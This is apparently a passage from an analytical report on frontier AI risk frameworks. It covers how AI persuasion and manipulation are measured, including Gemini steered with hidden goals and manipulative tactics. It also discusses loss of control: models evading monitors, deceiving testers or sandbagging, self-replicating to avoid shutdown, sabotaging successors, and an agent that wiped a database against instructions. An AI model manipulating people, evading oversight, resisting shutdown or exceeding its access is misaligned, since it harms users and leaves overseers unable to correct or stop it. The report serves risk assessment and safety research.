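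OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable gives it a stronger argument. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn said that persuasion was hard to test before release and harder to pin down than help with weapons or hacking. Persuasive ability can also do good. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with chatbots could lead people to question conspiracy theories. Still, OpenAI had already rated its models for persuasion, and Akbulut and colleagues have since tested one of Google's models on more than 10,000 people. The difficulty of measuring persuasion justifies caution about the results, but it is a weak reason not to test at all.

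The third premise is the most convincing for organised campaigns. An influence operation may consist of a thousand accounts that post harmless-looking messages, and testing the model alone would not reveal the connection between them. OpenAI can look for such patterns once people are using its products. It also supports technical standards and state laws on labelling AI-generated content, because it sees many of the problems as society-wide.

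Mowshowitz agrees that this approach suits moderately persuasive models. He does not believe society could respond, even with advance warning, to a model that can talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. OpenAI's confidence seems to vary. In one passage of its Governance Framework, it states that many manipulation risks "are best addressed" by measures such as monitoring, but in another it states only that they "may be". In July 2026, the European Commission's AI Office discussed with companies how information about real-world use could complement tests before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

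Another critic, the AI ethics researcher Courtney Radsch, told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might downgrade risks just as their models came close to posing them. OpenAI's models had already reached Medium for persuasion, and under the 2023 rules the company could not release a model that was still rated High after safeguards. Removing the category therefore removed a possible obstacle to future releases, though this does not prove that OpenAI removed it for that reason.

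### What each side would need to show

OpenAI would need to show that monitoring works quickly enough. If a campaign can swing an election in six weeks and investigators usually take ten weeks to find one, they will usually find it too late to prevent the harm. OpenAI could publish how long past operations ran before it stopped them and how many people they reached.

It would also need evidence that monitoring can detect manipulation in private conversations. A model that slowly isolates a user from friends may produce messages that each look affectionate and harmless. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that long conversations allow influence in steps too small to notice, and that people review very few conversations between users and AI.

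The critics would need to show how persuasive ability could plausibly lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Mowshowitz's argument is strongest for a Critical model, but he assumes that such a model is possible. A person whose answers move a few points on a questionnaire may not act on the new opinion, and friends, family and rival campaigns may soon change it again. El-Sayed and colleagues also note that core beliefs are especially hard to change. The critics' case would be much stronger if experiments showed that models kept getting more persuasive as they became more capable, that the effects lasted for months, and that people acted on their new opinions even when this required real sacrifices.

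Neither side has shown this much. OpenAI is probably right that monitoring is the better defence against influence operations, but it has not shown that monitoring would be enough for a model that is dangerous in private conversation. A research category would have suited this uncertainty, because it would not have required OpenAI to hold back a release over an unreliable score.

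## How manipulation is measured

Tests of manipulation are harder to automate than tests of hacking. A computer can check whether a model has broken into a practice network, but researchers have to question people before and after a conversation to learn whether a model has changed their minds. They pay thousands of participants, or save money by using other AI models in their place. Most experiments measure persuasion of every kind, honest or not, and few count the manipulative tactics a model uses.

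### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people and published the results in March 2026. They ran an experiment on each of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) in each of three countries, with 3,590 people in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. Participants marked a belief on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers then put each of them at random into one of three groups:

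- Explicit steering: the participant talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics to reach it.
- Non-explicit steering: Gemini had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and its instructions forbade it to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.
- Control: the participant turned over cards that favoured one side, and did not talk to Gemini.

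Conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then marked their belief again and made two choices that showed whether they would act on it. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and give part of a £3 bonus to a campaign group. In finance, they divided an imaginary £1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, then could ask to see an adviser and stake a further £1 on their choice. In health, they compared two food supplements and could consult an adviser or swap part of their bonus for a few days' supply. American and Indian participants had similar sums in their own currencies. The groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants believed their money was at stake.

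The table gives odds ratios, which compare the odds of each outcome after talking to Gemini with the odds after reading the cards. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio of 2 means the odds were twice as high after talking to Gemini. The first figure in each cell is for explicit steering and the second for non-explicit steering.

| Outcome | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief became much stronger | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
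| Belief changed sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Gave up or staked money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

Gemini had the most influence in finance. Among people who started out opposed to its goal, about 65% changed sides under explicit steering, compared with 35% of those who read the cards. The figures were about 49% and 31% in policy, and 55% and 46% in health.

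Actions changed less than beliefs. In the policy experiments, 40% of people signed the petition under explicit steering, compared with 34% after reading the cards, but the small rise in donations could have been due to chance. In finance, 62% staked money, compared with 52% in the control group. In health, neither action changed measurably, and Gemini under non-explicit steering was worse than the cards at strengthening people's views.

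These ratios depend partly on the scoring and on the quality of the cards. Moving from 49 to 51 counts as changing sides, just as moving from 10 to 90 does. Among participants whose beliefs the cards supported, the cards alone greatly strengthened those beliefs for 58% in health but only 17% in finance. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards may have been more appealing because they looked like focus-group reviews. Gemini's ratio of 4.76 in finance therefore reflects weak cards as well as a persuasive model.

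Results also varied by country. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and Americans differed from each other in 5 of 12. Indians were more likely to take action in the policy and health experiments, even though fewer of them became much surer of their views. In the policy experiments, Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their views and to donate. These comparisons combine people who talked to Gemini with people who read the cards, and Akbulut and colleagues give no odds ratios for separate countries, so the figures do not show how much Gemini influenced beliefs or actions in each country.

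### Trying to manipulate and succeeding

Akbulut and colleagues also measured Gemini's propensity to manipulate. They used another AI model to check its replies in the policy experiments for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering, where nobody had asked Gemini to manipulate anyone.

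Explicit instructions more than tripled the rate of manipulative replies, yet participants in the two groups changed their minds and acted at about the same rate. Participants were less likely to move towards Gemini's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations. Appeals to fear or guilt may have been counterproductive, or Gemini may have used fear mainly with people who were already resisting.

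The counts are uncertain too. The AI judge was about 95% accurate on clear examples labelled by experts, but only 57% accurate on difficult ones labelled by other people. It is often hard to say whether a warning about a policy exaggerates the danger, and careful readers may disagree.

King (2026) wrote in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google bases its model testing on these evaluations, but cautioned that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere.

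### What makes a model persuasive

The largest study of AI persuasion is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared participants' opinions afterwards with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

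Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. Larger models were also more persuasive, by about 1.6 points on a 100-point scale for each tenfold increase in computing power. But the training developers do after a model's initial training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably of the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a model to predict which of at least twelve possible replies would change a person's mind most, and sent that reply. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the older GPT-4o. Someone with a modest budget might therefore be able to build a persuasive model that isn't subject to a frontier company's safeguards. Personalisation, which many people fear most, added less than half a point.

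The most effective instruction, to provide plenty of facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Instructions to appeal to people's moral values were less effective than the simple instruction.

The instruction to use facts also made the models less accurate. Across all the experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time with this instruction and 78% with others. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved opinions by about 16 points on average and 26 among people who had disagreed at first, and an estimated 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

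The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims but did not become more persuasive. The errors make it harder to distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation, because a model can appear to persuade with evidence when nearly a third of it is wrong.

### Voters in real elections

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested models during actual election campaigns. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The researchers instructed the model to stay respectful and factual and to tailor its arguments to the person.

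*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations increased support for the model's candidate by about 2 to 3 points out of 100. The effect was larger among people who opposed that candidate. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. About a third of the effect remained a month later.

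*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports that similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland produced shifts of about 10 points. An experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs also produced a double-digit shift. The shifts may have been smaller in the US presidential race because Americans had already heard a great deal about Harris and Trump, and had less to learn about them than about an unfamiliar ballot measure.

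Every model tested made more inaccurate claims when promoting right-leaning candidates than when promoting left-leaning ones, in every country. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the experiments do not show what would happen if a chatbot hid its purpose.

### Expert persuaders and real actions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with skilled people, who could win up to £1,000 for doing well. Ordinary online workers moved opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, the best performers in a persuasion tournament by 7.2 and elite debaters by 8.3. The models averaged about 13 or 14. None of 275 individual workers and debaters matched that average, even after 43 debaters had practised for about eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them.

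The models' main advantage was speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while a model produced 294 words almost immediately. When the researchers made a model write at a debater's length and speed, it did no better than the debaters who had practised. Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

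Changing an opinion is easier than getting someone to act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and supplying facts about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The models changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the increase in signing was mostly among people who already did.

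A developer therefore cannot infer a model's effect on behaviour from its effect on opinions. It also has to interpret behaviour carefully, because a signature from someone who already agreed is evidence that the model mobilised them, possibly without changing their beliefs.

In the comparison with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues also let people donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by about 7 pence per person, and a model increased them by 21 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered people another chance to donate and detected no effect from either. The model's effect on political opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, when the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

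### Models persuading other models

Human experiments are slow and expensive, so Shanghai AI Lab uses an AI model as the target. In its attitude reversal test, a model tries to talk a fixed "voter" model out of its position. The shift score measures how far the voter's opinion moves in the intended direction. A positive score counts as a success, zero means no change, and a negative score means the attempt backfired. In a separate voting test, the model tries to change how other models vote.

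Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* gives results for ten models:

| Model | Average shift | Successful attitude reversals | Successful vote manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 5.21 | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Thinking) | 4.87 | 98.8% | 77.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 4.37 | 90.7% | 91.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.97 | 97.1% | 83.6% |
| Kimi-K2 | 3.96 | 89.0% | 71.4% |
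| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 3.64 | 82.2% | 94.4% |
| Grok-4 | 3.62 | 92.2% | 79.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 3.37 | 95.3% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 3.25 | 95.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.69 | 82.6% | 65.3% |

The report does not give the end points of the shift scale, so the scores are better for ranking models than for judging the size of a shift. The rankings also differ between tests, with Doubao having the lowest success rate in attitude reversal and the highest in vote manipulation. Model size was a poor predictor of scores, since a model with 36 billion parameters outperformed several much larger ones. GPT-5.2's low scores could mean that it is less persuasive or that it is less likely to try.

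The lab also trained two models to resist persuasion. It started with 9,566 records of human behaviour and used GPT-4o to add the reasoning and personality that might explain how each person resisted. It first trained each model to imitate these examples, then trained it against persuaders and rewarded it for keeping strongly held positions. The lab reports that this cut the average shift by 62.36% for a small Qwen model and 48.94% for a larger one, without making them worse at other tasks. The small model's individual scores imply a cut nearer 60%, because they average 3.33 before training, not the 3.56 in the lab's table.

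This training protects AI agents from manipulation, which could help, for example, a company's purchasing agent deal with a dishonest seller's agent. It does not protect people, and the persuading models remain as persuasive as before. An agent that learns to hold its position may also reject good reasons for changing it, so the lab would need to test whether the agent still accepts sound corrections.

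Results on simulated targets may not apply to people, for several reasons. The lab found that models are biased towards compliance, which it attributes partly to training that rewards them for pleasing users. In its earlier experiments on people, weaker persuaders often made participants hold their original views more firmly, but this seldom happened with the voter model. A simulated target also doesn't discuss the conversation with friends afterwards or forget it over the following month, as a person might.

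Replacing people with simulated participants can change how the persuading model behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues did this, the share of Gemini's replies containing manipulative tactics under explicit steering rose from 30.3% to 64.5%. They think this was because the simulated participants behaved differently, though they were also able to give Gemini harsher instructions when no real person was involved. Simulations are a cheap way to decide which models to test on people, but a poor basis for a risk rating.

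### Outside the laboratory

Political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with members of the public, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. Their use of the method does not show that it works. A developer that uncovers an influence operation can count its accounts and messages. To measure the effect, it would also need to know who read the messages and how their opinions changed compared with those of similar people who had not read them.

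The evidence is better on how hard it is to get an audience. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) paid for advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a political chatbot. They spent about $200 and got 55 conversations. In a second campaign, they offered $1 for taking part. Of the 8,253 people who saw that advertisement, only 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages.

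Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded, compared with $100 for ordinary video advertising. But they assumed that chatbots would be as effective in real life as in their experiments, while videos would be only 1% as effective in real life as in experiments. The median estimate for videos from the experts they consulted was 14%. At that rate, a video campaign would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot.

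### From changed beliefs to changed votes

Suppose an election has 5 million voters, and a conversation with a model moves each of them 3 points towards one candidate on a 100-point scale. Most people's opinions change slightly, but their votes stay the same. Only people who were less than 3 points from the middle, on the other candidate's side, change their vote. Suppose they make up 1% of voters, because most people feel strongly about the election.

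If every voter talked to the model just before voting, 50,000 votes would change. But suppose the campaign has to find its audience through advertisements, and 1% of voters respond. The model then talks to 50,000 people and changes 500 votes. If the conversations take place a month before the election and a third of the effect lasts, about 167 of those changes remain. If the rival campaign wins back half of these people, about 83 remain.

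| Situation | People who talk to the model | Votes changed at first | Still changed on election day | After the rival responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements, a month early | 50,000 | 500 | 167 | 83 |
| The same, with a model twice as persuasive | 50,000 | 1,000 | 333 | 167 |
| A popular assistant, a month early | 2,000,000 | 20,000 | 6,667 | 3,333 |
| A popular assistant, up to election day, with no response | 2,000,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

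Making the model twice as persuasive roughly doubles the number of switched votes, but putting the same arguments into an assistant that 40% of voters already use multiplies it by 40. A campaign that builds its own chatbot is therefore less of a danger than whoever controls an assistant with millions of users. Each vote that switches from one candidate to the other moves the margin by two, so 20,000 switched votes could reverse a lead of almost 40,000.

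The persistence estimate has some support. About a third of the effect lasted a month in the American election experiment, and 36% to 42% did in the large British study. The effect of counter-messages is much less certain, because most experiments expose people to only one side. A rival could use an equally persuasive model, or warn voters that the chatbot is biased. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* supports the second approach with an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions. A label that only identifies the speaker as an AI would probably do little. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot was about equally persuasive whether it claimed to be a human or an AI.

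### How close the models come to the thresholds

In experiments with short text conversations, current models come close to producing the changes in belief and behaviour that Google's manipulation threshold requires. They beat expert human persuaders, and they can get people to sign petitions and give away money. None of these experiments shows the severe harm that the threshold also requires. Participants gave up at most a few pounds, the effects faded, and people had agreed to take part.

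The best models are now above Medium on OpenAI's 2023 scale for persuasion. A model might affect an election as much as High required if it worked through a popular assistant in a close race, but nobody has shown this happening. The evidence is even further from showing that any model reaches Critical.

These experiments provide little evidence about the long conversations and hidden influence that the European Code stresses. Most of the conversations were between strangers and lasted less than 15 minutes. Someone might talk to a companion app every day for a year, and a developer that tested only single conversations could not rule out that the app's model had crossed a threshold.

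## What counts as loss of control

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. OpenAI and the EU's Code of Practice both define it in nearly these words. The definition depends on what people can do, not on how much harm follows. A model that its operators can no longer reliably direct meets the definition even if it only wastes electricity, whereas a criminal's use of a fully controllable model to cause a blackout does not.

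The abilities to direct, modify and shut down an AI system can fail separately. For example, a pharmacy chain might use an AI agent, a model that acts on its own through software, to order stock. The managers can no longer direct the agent if it keeps ordering after they tell it to stop. They can't modify it if retraining fails to remove this behavior, and they can't shut it down if copies keep running elsewhere. The ability to shut it down matters most, because managers who can still do so can usually limit the damage from losing the other two abilities.

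### Causes and routes

Misalignment can cause loss of control, but the two are different. If operators notice a misaligned agent and switch it off, they still have control. Control can also fail without misalignment. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, call such cases "pure malfunctions". For instance, a faulty update might stop an agent that runs a power grid from receiving commands.

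The frameworks focus on three routes by which a model could undermine control:

- Deception keeps people from intervening, because they don't know that anything is wrong. The EU's Code includes models that detect a test and deliberately do badly on it.
- Self-replication makes shutdown harder. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, by Shanghai AI Lab, defines it as an agent setting up a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. Turning off one machine then leaves the others running.
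- Unsupervised AI research could let a model pass on aims that its developers never chose. Anthropic is concerned that models in wide use inside an AI company could manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence about their safety.

Shanghai AI Lab uses "uncontrolled AI research" differently, for a model that appears to share its developers' goals but secretly pursues a different goal. Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* adds "misevolution", in which an agent learns unsafe shortcuts from its own stored memories or makes and reuses harmful tools.

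People can also lose control by gradually handing decisions to AI, without any escape or deception. AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, a summary of Shanghai AI Lab's approach, calls this passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems themselves undermine people's control. Center for Humane Technology's *Why Loss of Control Is Not Science Fiction* attributes passive loss of control to excessive trust, systems too complex to follow, and competition. For example, a bank might stop reviewing its AI's loan decisions because rivals that skip the review are faster.

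An expert interviewed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* considers a loss of control too gradual to notice the most dangerous scenario, because no single event would prompt anyone to respond. But a slow change gives people more chances to reverse it if someone is tracking it. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) includes both rapid escape and gradual change among the possible pathways, while Stix and colleagues leave gradual disempowerment out of their analysis because it is so uncertain.

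### Brief and lasting loss of control

The 2025 International AI Safety Report defines loss of control more narrowly than the EU's Code, requiring that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coding agent that wiped a company's database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The case arguably meets the Code's definition, because the company could not reliably direct the agent, but it does not meet the Safety Report's, because people easily regained control.

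To separate such cases from lasting ones, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works on advanced AI. They found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the cost. They compared the scenarios by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence, which includes how hard it is to stop the AI system and the damage it has already set in motion. For example, if an agent released a dangerous virus, the epidemic would continue even if engineers shut the agent down within a minute.

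The review led to three degrees of loss of control:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can do it, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

The boundary between Deviation and Bounded is about $1.4 billion in losses, a figure taken from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks and adjusted for inflation. The least costly of the 12 scenarios would cause about $30 billion in losses, so none of them is a Deviation.

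Costs are an imperfect way to measure persistence. Stix and colleagues used the same estimate for severity and persistence, so their graph can't distinguish an expensive accident that ends in an hour from an equally expensive one that lasts for years. The three degrees also don't fit a nearly harmless program that nobody can ever remove from the internet, because its effects are as mild as a Deviation's but the loss of control is permanent.

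### What the frameworks measure

The frameworks measure capability, propensity, the speed of AI research, or some combination.

| Document | What it measures | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Capabilities, propensities and circumstances of use | Each company sets its own |
| OpenAI, Governance Framework | Autonomy, deception and unauthorised action | Three tiers |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Stealth and situational awareness | One Tracked level |
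| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Speed and automation of AI research | Two Critical levels |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Ability to commit sabotage, given the model's access | One threshold |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Automation and speed of AI research | One threshold |
| *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* | Deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication | Yellow and red lines |

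OpenAI adds two cases to the basic definition: a model evading the controls of its developer or user, and a model acting autonomously in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The second case, which resembles part of California's law, covers some harm that people could still stop. For example, an agent might empty a supplier's bank account in ten seconds and then shut down as soon as its owner told it to.

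The clause avoids the question of whether software can commit a crime, but it is hard to apply. Theft and extortion usually depend on intent. A person who transfers the wrong sum by mistake isn't a thief, so an investigator would have to decide what counts as a mistake by an agent. The EU's Code has a broader version, "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in the same position would have.

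OpenAI's three tiers combine skill at work with skill at deception:

- A Tier 1 model reliably completes complex tasks but falls short of human experts. It deceives only in narrow situations where testers have strongly prompted it to.
- A Tier 2 model roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks. It can reliably avoid detection, even when people monitor its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works).
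- A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods. Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading control.

OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement, and expects they may change substantially. The two skills may not develop together, and the tiers don't make clear where to place a model that writes software better than any human but is poor at hiding what it does.

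Google assesses a model's capabilities separately from the risk it poses. A model reaches the stealth and situational awareness level if it can learn enough about its surroundings and evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google then periodically reassesses the risk, taking into account the model's propensities and Google's own defences. The reassessment covers high-risk uses inside the company, where a model could do harm before any outside release.

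Google's two research levels are more demanding. A model reaches the acceleration level once its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Google recommends stronger protection for the weights of these models than for those of models that reach its cyber or manipulation thresholds, because anyone who stole the weights could use them to develop even more powerful AI.

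Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets. Such a system must also be capable enough that it could plausibly commit sabotage that would permanently and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. The threshold covers this sabotage whether the system formed the aim itself or someone directed it.

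A model meets Anthropic's research threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automation could plausibly be a substantial cause of a doubling in the rate of AI progress. Doubling the rate means achieving two years of progress in one. For example, if ordinary progress multiplied a model's effective computing power by 9 each year, double the rate would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

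Shanghai AI Lab also applies its red and yellow lines to loss of control. AI45Lab attributes the risk to a model's "control-undermining propensity". That explains active loss of control but not passive loss of control, which can happen even if the model never resists anyone.

### What each measure would miss

Measuring capability is useful as an early warning, because a model that cannot evade simple monitoring is unlikely to evade better monitoring. But it does not distinguish a trustworthy model from a treacherous one with the same skills. It can also miss the risk from a weak model with too much access. For example, an agent that has been given the password to a hospital's records could delete them without any skill at deception.

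Propensity is closer to what people want to know, which is whether a model will misbehave. But a model may behave well because it recognises a test, and testers can easily miss rare misbehaviour. If a model sabotages one task in 100,000, testers who watch 10,000 tasks have about a 90% chance of seeing no sabotage. A company that ran the model on ten million tasks a day would face about 100 cases of sabotage each day.

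Developers measure the speed of AI research because faster progress leaves people less time to test models and improve safeguards. They can also measure it without relying on a model to show its abilities. Google uses its own rate of progress as evidence because it doesn't expect anyone else to put much more effort into AI research than it does.

But research could speed up while people remained fully in control, and a model that could sabotage a power company might not speed up research at all. Extra staff or computing power could also explain faster progress. Timing is another problem, because Google's acceleration level applies only after progress has sped up, whereas Anthropic can act on acceleration it merely expects.

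Stix and colleagues recommend looking beyond the model itself to where people use it, what tools it has, and what it has permission to do. For example, an agent that checks invoices needs permission to read them but not to pay them. Organisations can apply such limits without first working out what the model can do or is inclined to do. The limits become less reliable if a model can break through them or persuade someone to remove them.

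### Testing the definitions

A travel company's agent may read bookings but not change them. It finds an administrator's password and cancels 4,000 bookings before an engineer stops it 40 minutes later. This is a brief loss of control under the EU's wording, though probably too small to count as a systemic risk. It falls outside the Safety Report's definition, and Stix and colleagues would call it a Deviation. AI45Lab might class it as an accident if the agent misjudged what it was allowed to do, or as loss of control if it was trying to get around its limits.

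What the agent did during the 40 minutes matters more than how long it ran. The company can restore cancelled bookings, but if the agent had set up a working copy of itself on an outside server, stopping the original would not have been enough. Even a harmless case is worth recording, because the next agent to find a password may have access to something more important.

If criminals steal a model's weights and run them on their own computers, they can direct, modify or shut down the stolen copy, but the developer cannot. Because someone still controls the model, this would be misuse under AI45Lab's categories. The EU's wording is less clear because it refers to "humans" without specifying which ones. The case is best read as misuse unless the criminals also lose control. Theft makes losing control more likely because, as Google points out, whoever has the weights may run the model without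 adequate oversight.

Misuse can also turn into loss of control. A user might give a model money and rented servers, tell it to spread, and order it to ignore any later command to stop. This is misuse at first, because the model is doing what its user wants. It also becomes loss of control once the user can no longer stop the model, even though the model is still following its original instructions. Refusal training might prevent the misuse, but after the model has spread, people would need ways to find the copies and cut off their computing power. A framework that puts each incident in only one category could overlook one of these two kinds of safeguard.

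The hardest case is an institution that can no longer work without its AI. For example, a benefits agency might let a model decide claims and, over ten years, lose the staff who knew how to decide them. Each remaining official approves 2,000 decisions in an eight-hour day, or one about every 14 seconds. The agency could switch the model off, but a million people would stop receiving their benefits.

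AI45Lab's passive category covers this case, and the EU's definition may too, depending on whether "ability" means technical or practical ability. OpenAI's tiers and Google's stealth level would not detect it, because the model has no need to deceive anyone. But dependence alone isn't loss of control. Hospitals depend on electricity but still make their own decisions. The agency still has control if its staff can recognise bad decisions, correct the model, and replace it before people suffer serious harm. The agency could test this by running a small office without the model for a week each year.

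### From loss of control to catastrophe

People who fear that loss of control could end in catastrophe often rely on an argument with four premises:

1. AI systems will become capable enough to defeat attempts to control them.
2. Some of these systems will have aims that conflict with what people want.
3. Oversight will be too weak to stop them in time.
4. A capable, misaligned system that nobody stops will cause a catastrophe.

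One objection to the capability premise is that it's uncertain how fast the necessary skills will develop. According to the House of Lords Library, experts disagree about when, if ever, active loss of control will become a significant risk. Supporters can reply that some of the skills already exist, since GPT-6 Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser. But an escaped model would also have to find computers powerful enough to run on and keep using them while people searched for it, and Astra's cyber results don't show that a model could do this.

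The House of Lords Library notes that nobody knows whether AI systems that could undermine control would do so. They might not, because developers train models to be helpful and models have no evolved instinct for survival. The usual reply is that almost any goal could give a model a reason to avoid shutdown, since a model that is shut down can't finish its task. Training also rewards behaviour that looks good to whoever is grading it, which may not be the behaviour people want. These arguments make dangerous aims plausible but don't show how common they will be.

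Stix and colleagues argue that a pure malfunction, as well as misalignment, could cause loss of control, so it could happen even if developers had solved the alignment problem. However, a malfunctioning system would usually be easier to contain because it wouldn't strategically resist containment.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found developers' safeguards against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped", with most companies describing open research questions instead of working protections. An optimist can argue that people decide what access AI systems get and have strong reasons to keep them under control, but competition may lead companies to give AI more access before they can supervise it properly.

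Some plans have since become more specific. Anthropic intends to keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for signs of trouble. This would allow far more checking than people could do alone, but it only works if that AI is trustworthy. Anthropic warns that once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, people must consider whether it has manipulated the evidence.

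Even if the first three premises are true, catastrophe doesn't necessarily follow. The House of Lords Library says the effects would depend on the system's powers and objectives. A misaligned agent with access to one shop's accounts could ruin the shop but not the country. Supporters reply that a capable system could acquire more power, or that people might give it control of weapons or financial systems. Sabotage could also cause harm later, for example by hiding a flaw in the next generation of models. These replies show how a catastrophe could happen, but the word "will" in the fourth premise is too strong.

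Stix and colleagues expect society to enter a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough ability and access to cause loss of control if something goes wrong. They think it highly unlikely that society would then avoid loss of control forever. This conclusion depends heavily on whether safeguards improve. With a constant 1% chance each year, the chance of at least one loss of control within a century is about 63%. If better safeguards halved the yearly chance every decade, the total chance would never exceed about 18%.

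## How loss-of-control risk is tested

Developers and outside evaluators have to rely on indirect evidence about the risk of a lasting loss of control, because a positive result in a direct test would itself be a disaster. They check whether a model has the skills it would need to escape its operators, measure how much AI is speeding up AI research, and give models incentives to break rules to see how often they do.

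### Agents that copy or change themselves

Version 1.5 of Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* adds a scenario to its self-replication tests in which computing resources are scarce and the agent faces a persistent threat of shutdown. The lab looks for agents that keep acquiring resources or act to preserve themselves. The threat of shutdown helps testers distinguish propensity from ability. Ordering an agent to copy itself tests only whether it can, but if it copies itself to avoid shutdown without being ordered to, testers also learn that it might do so on its own initiative.

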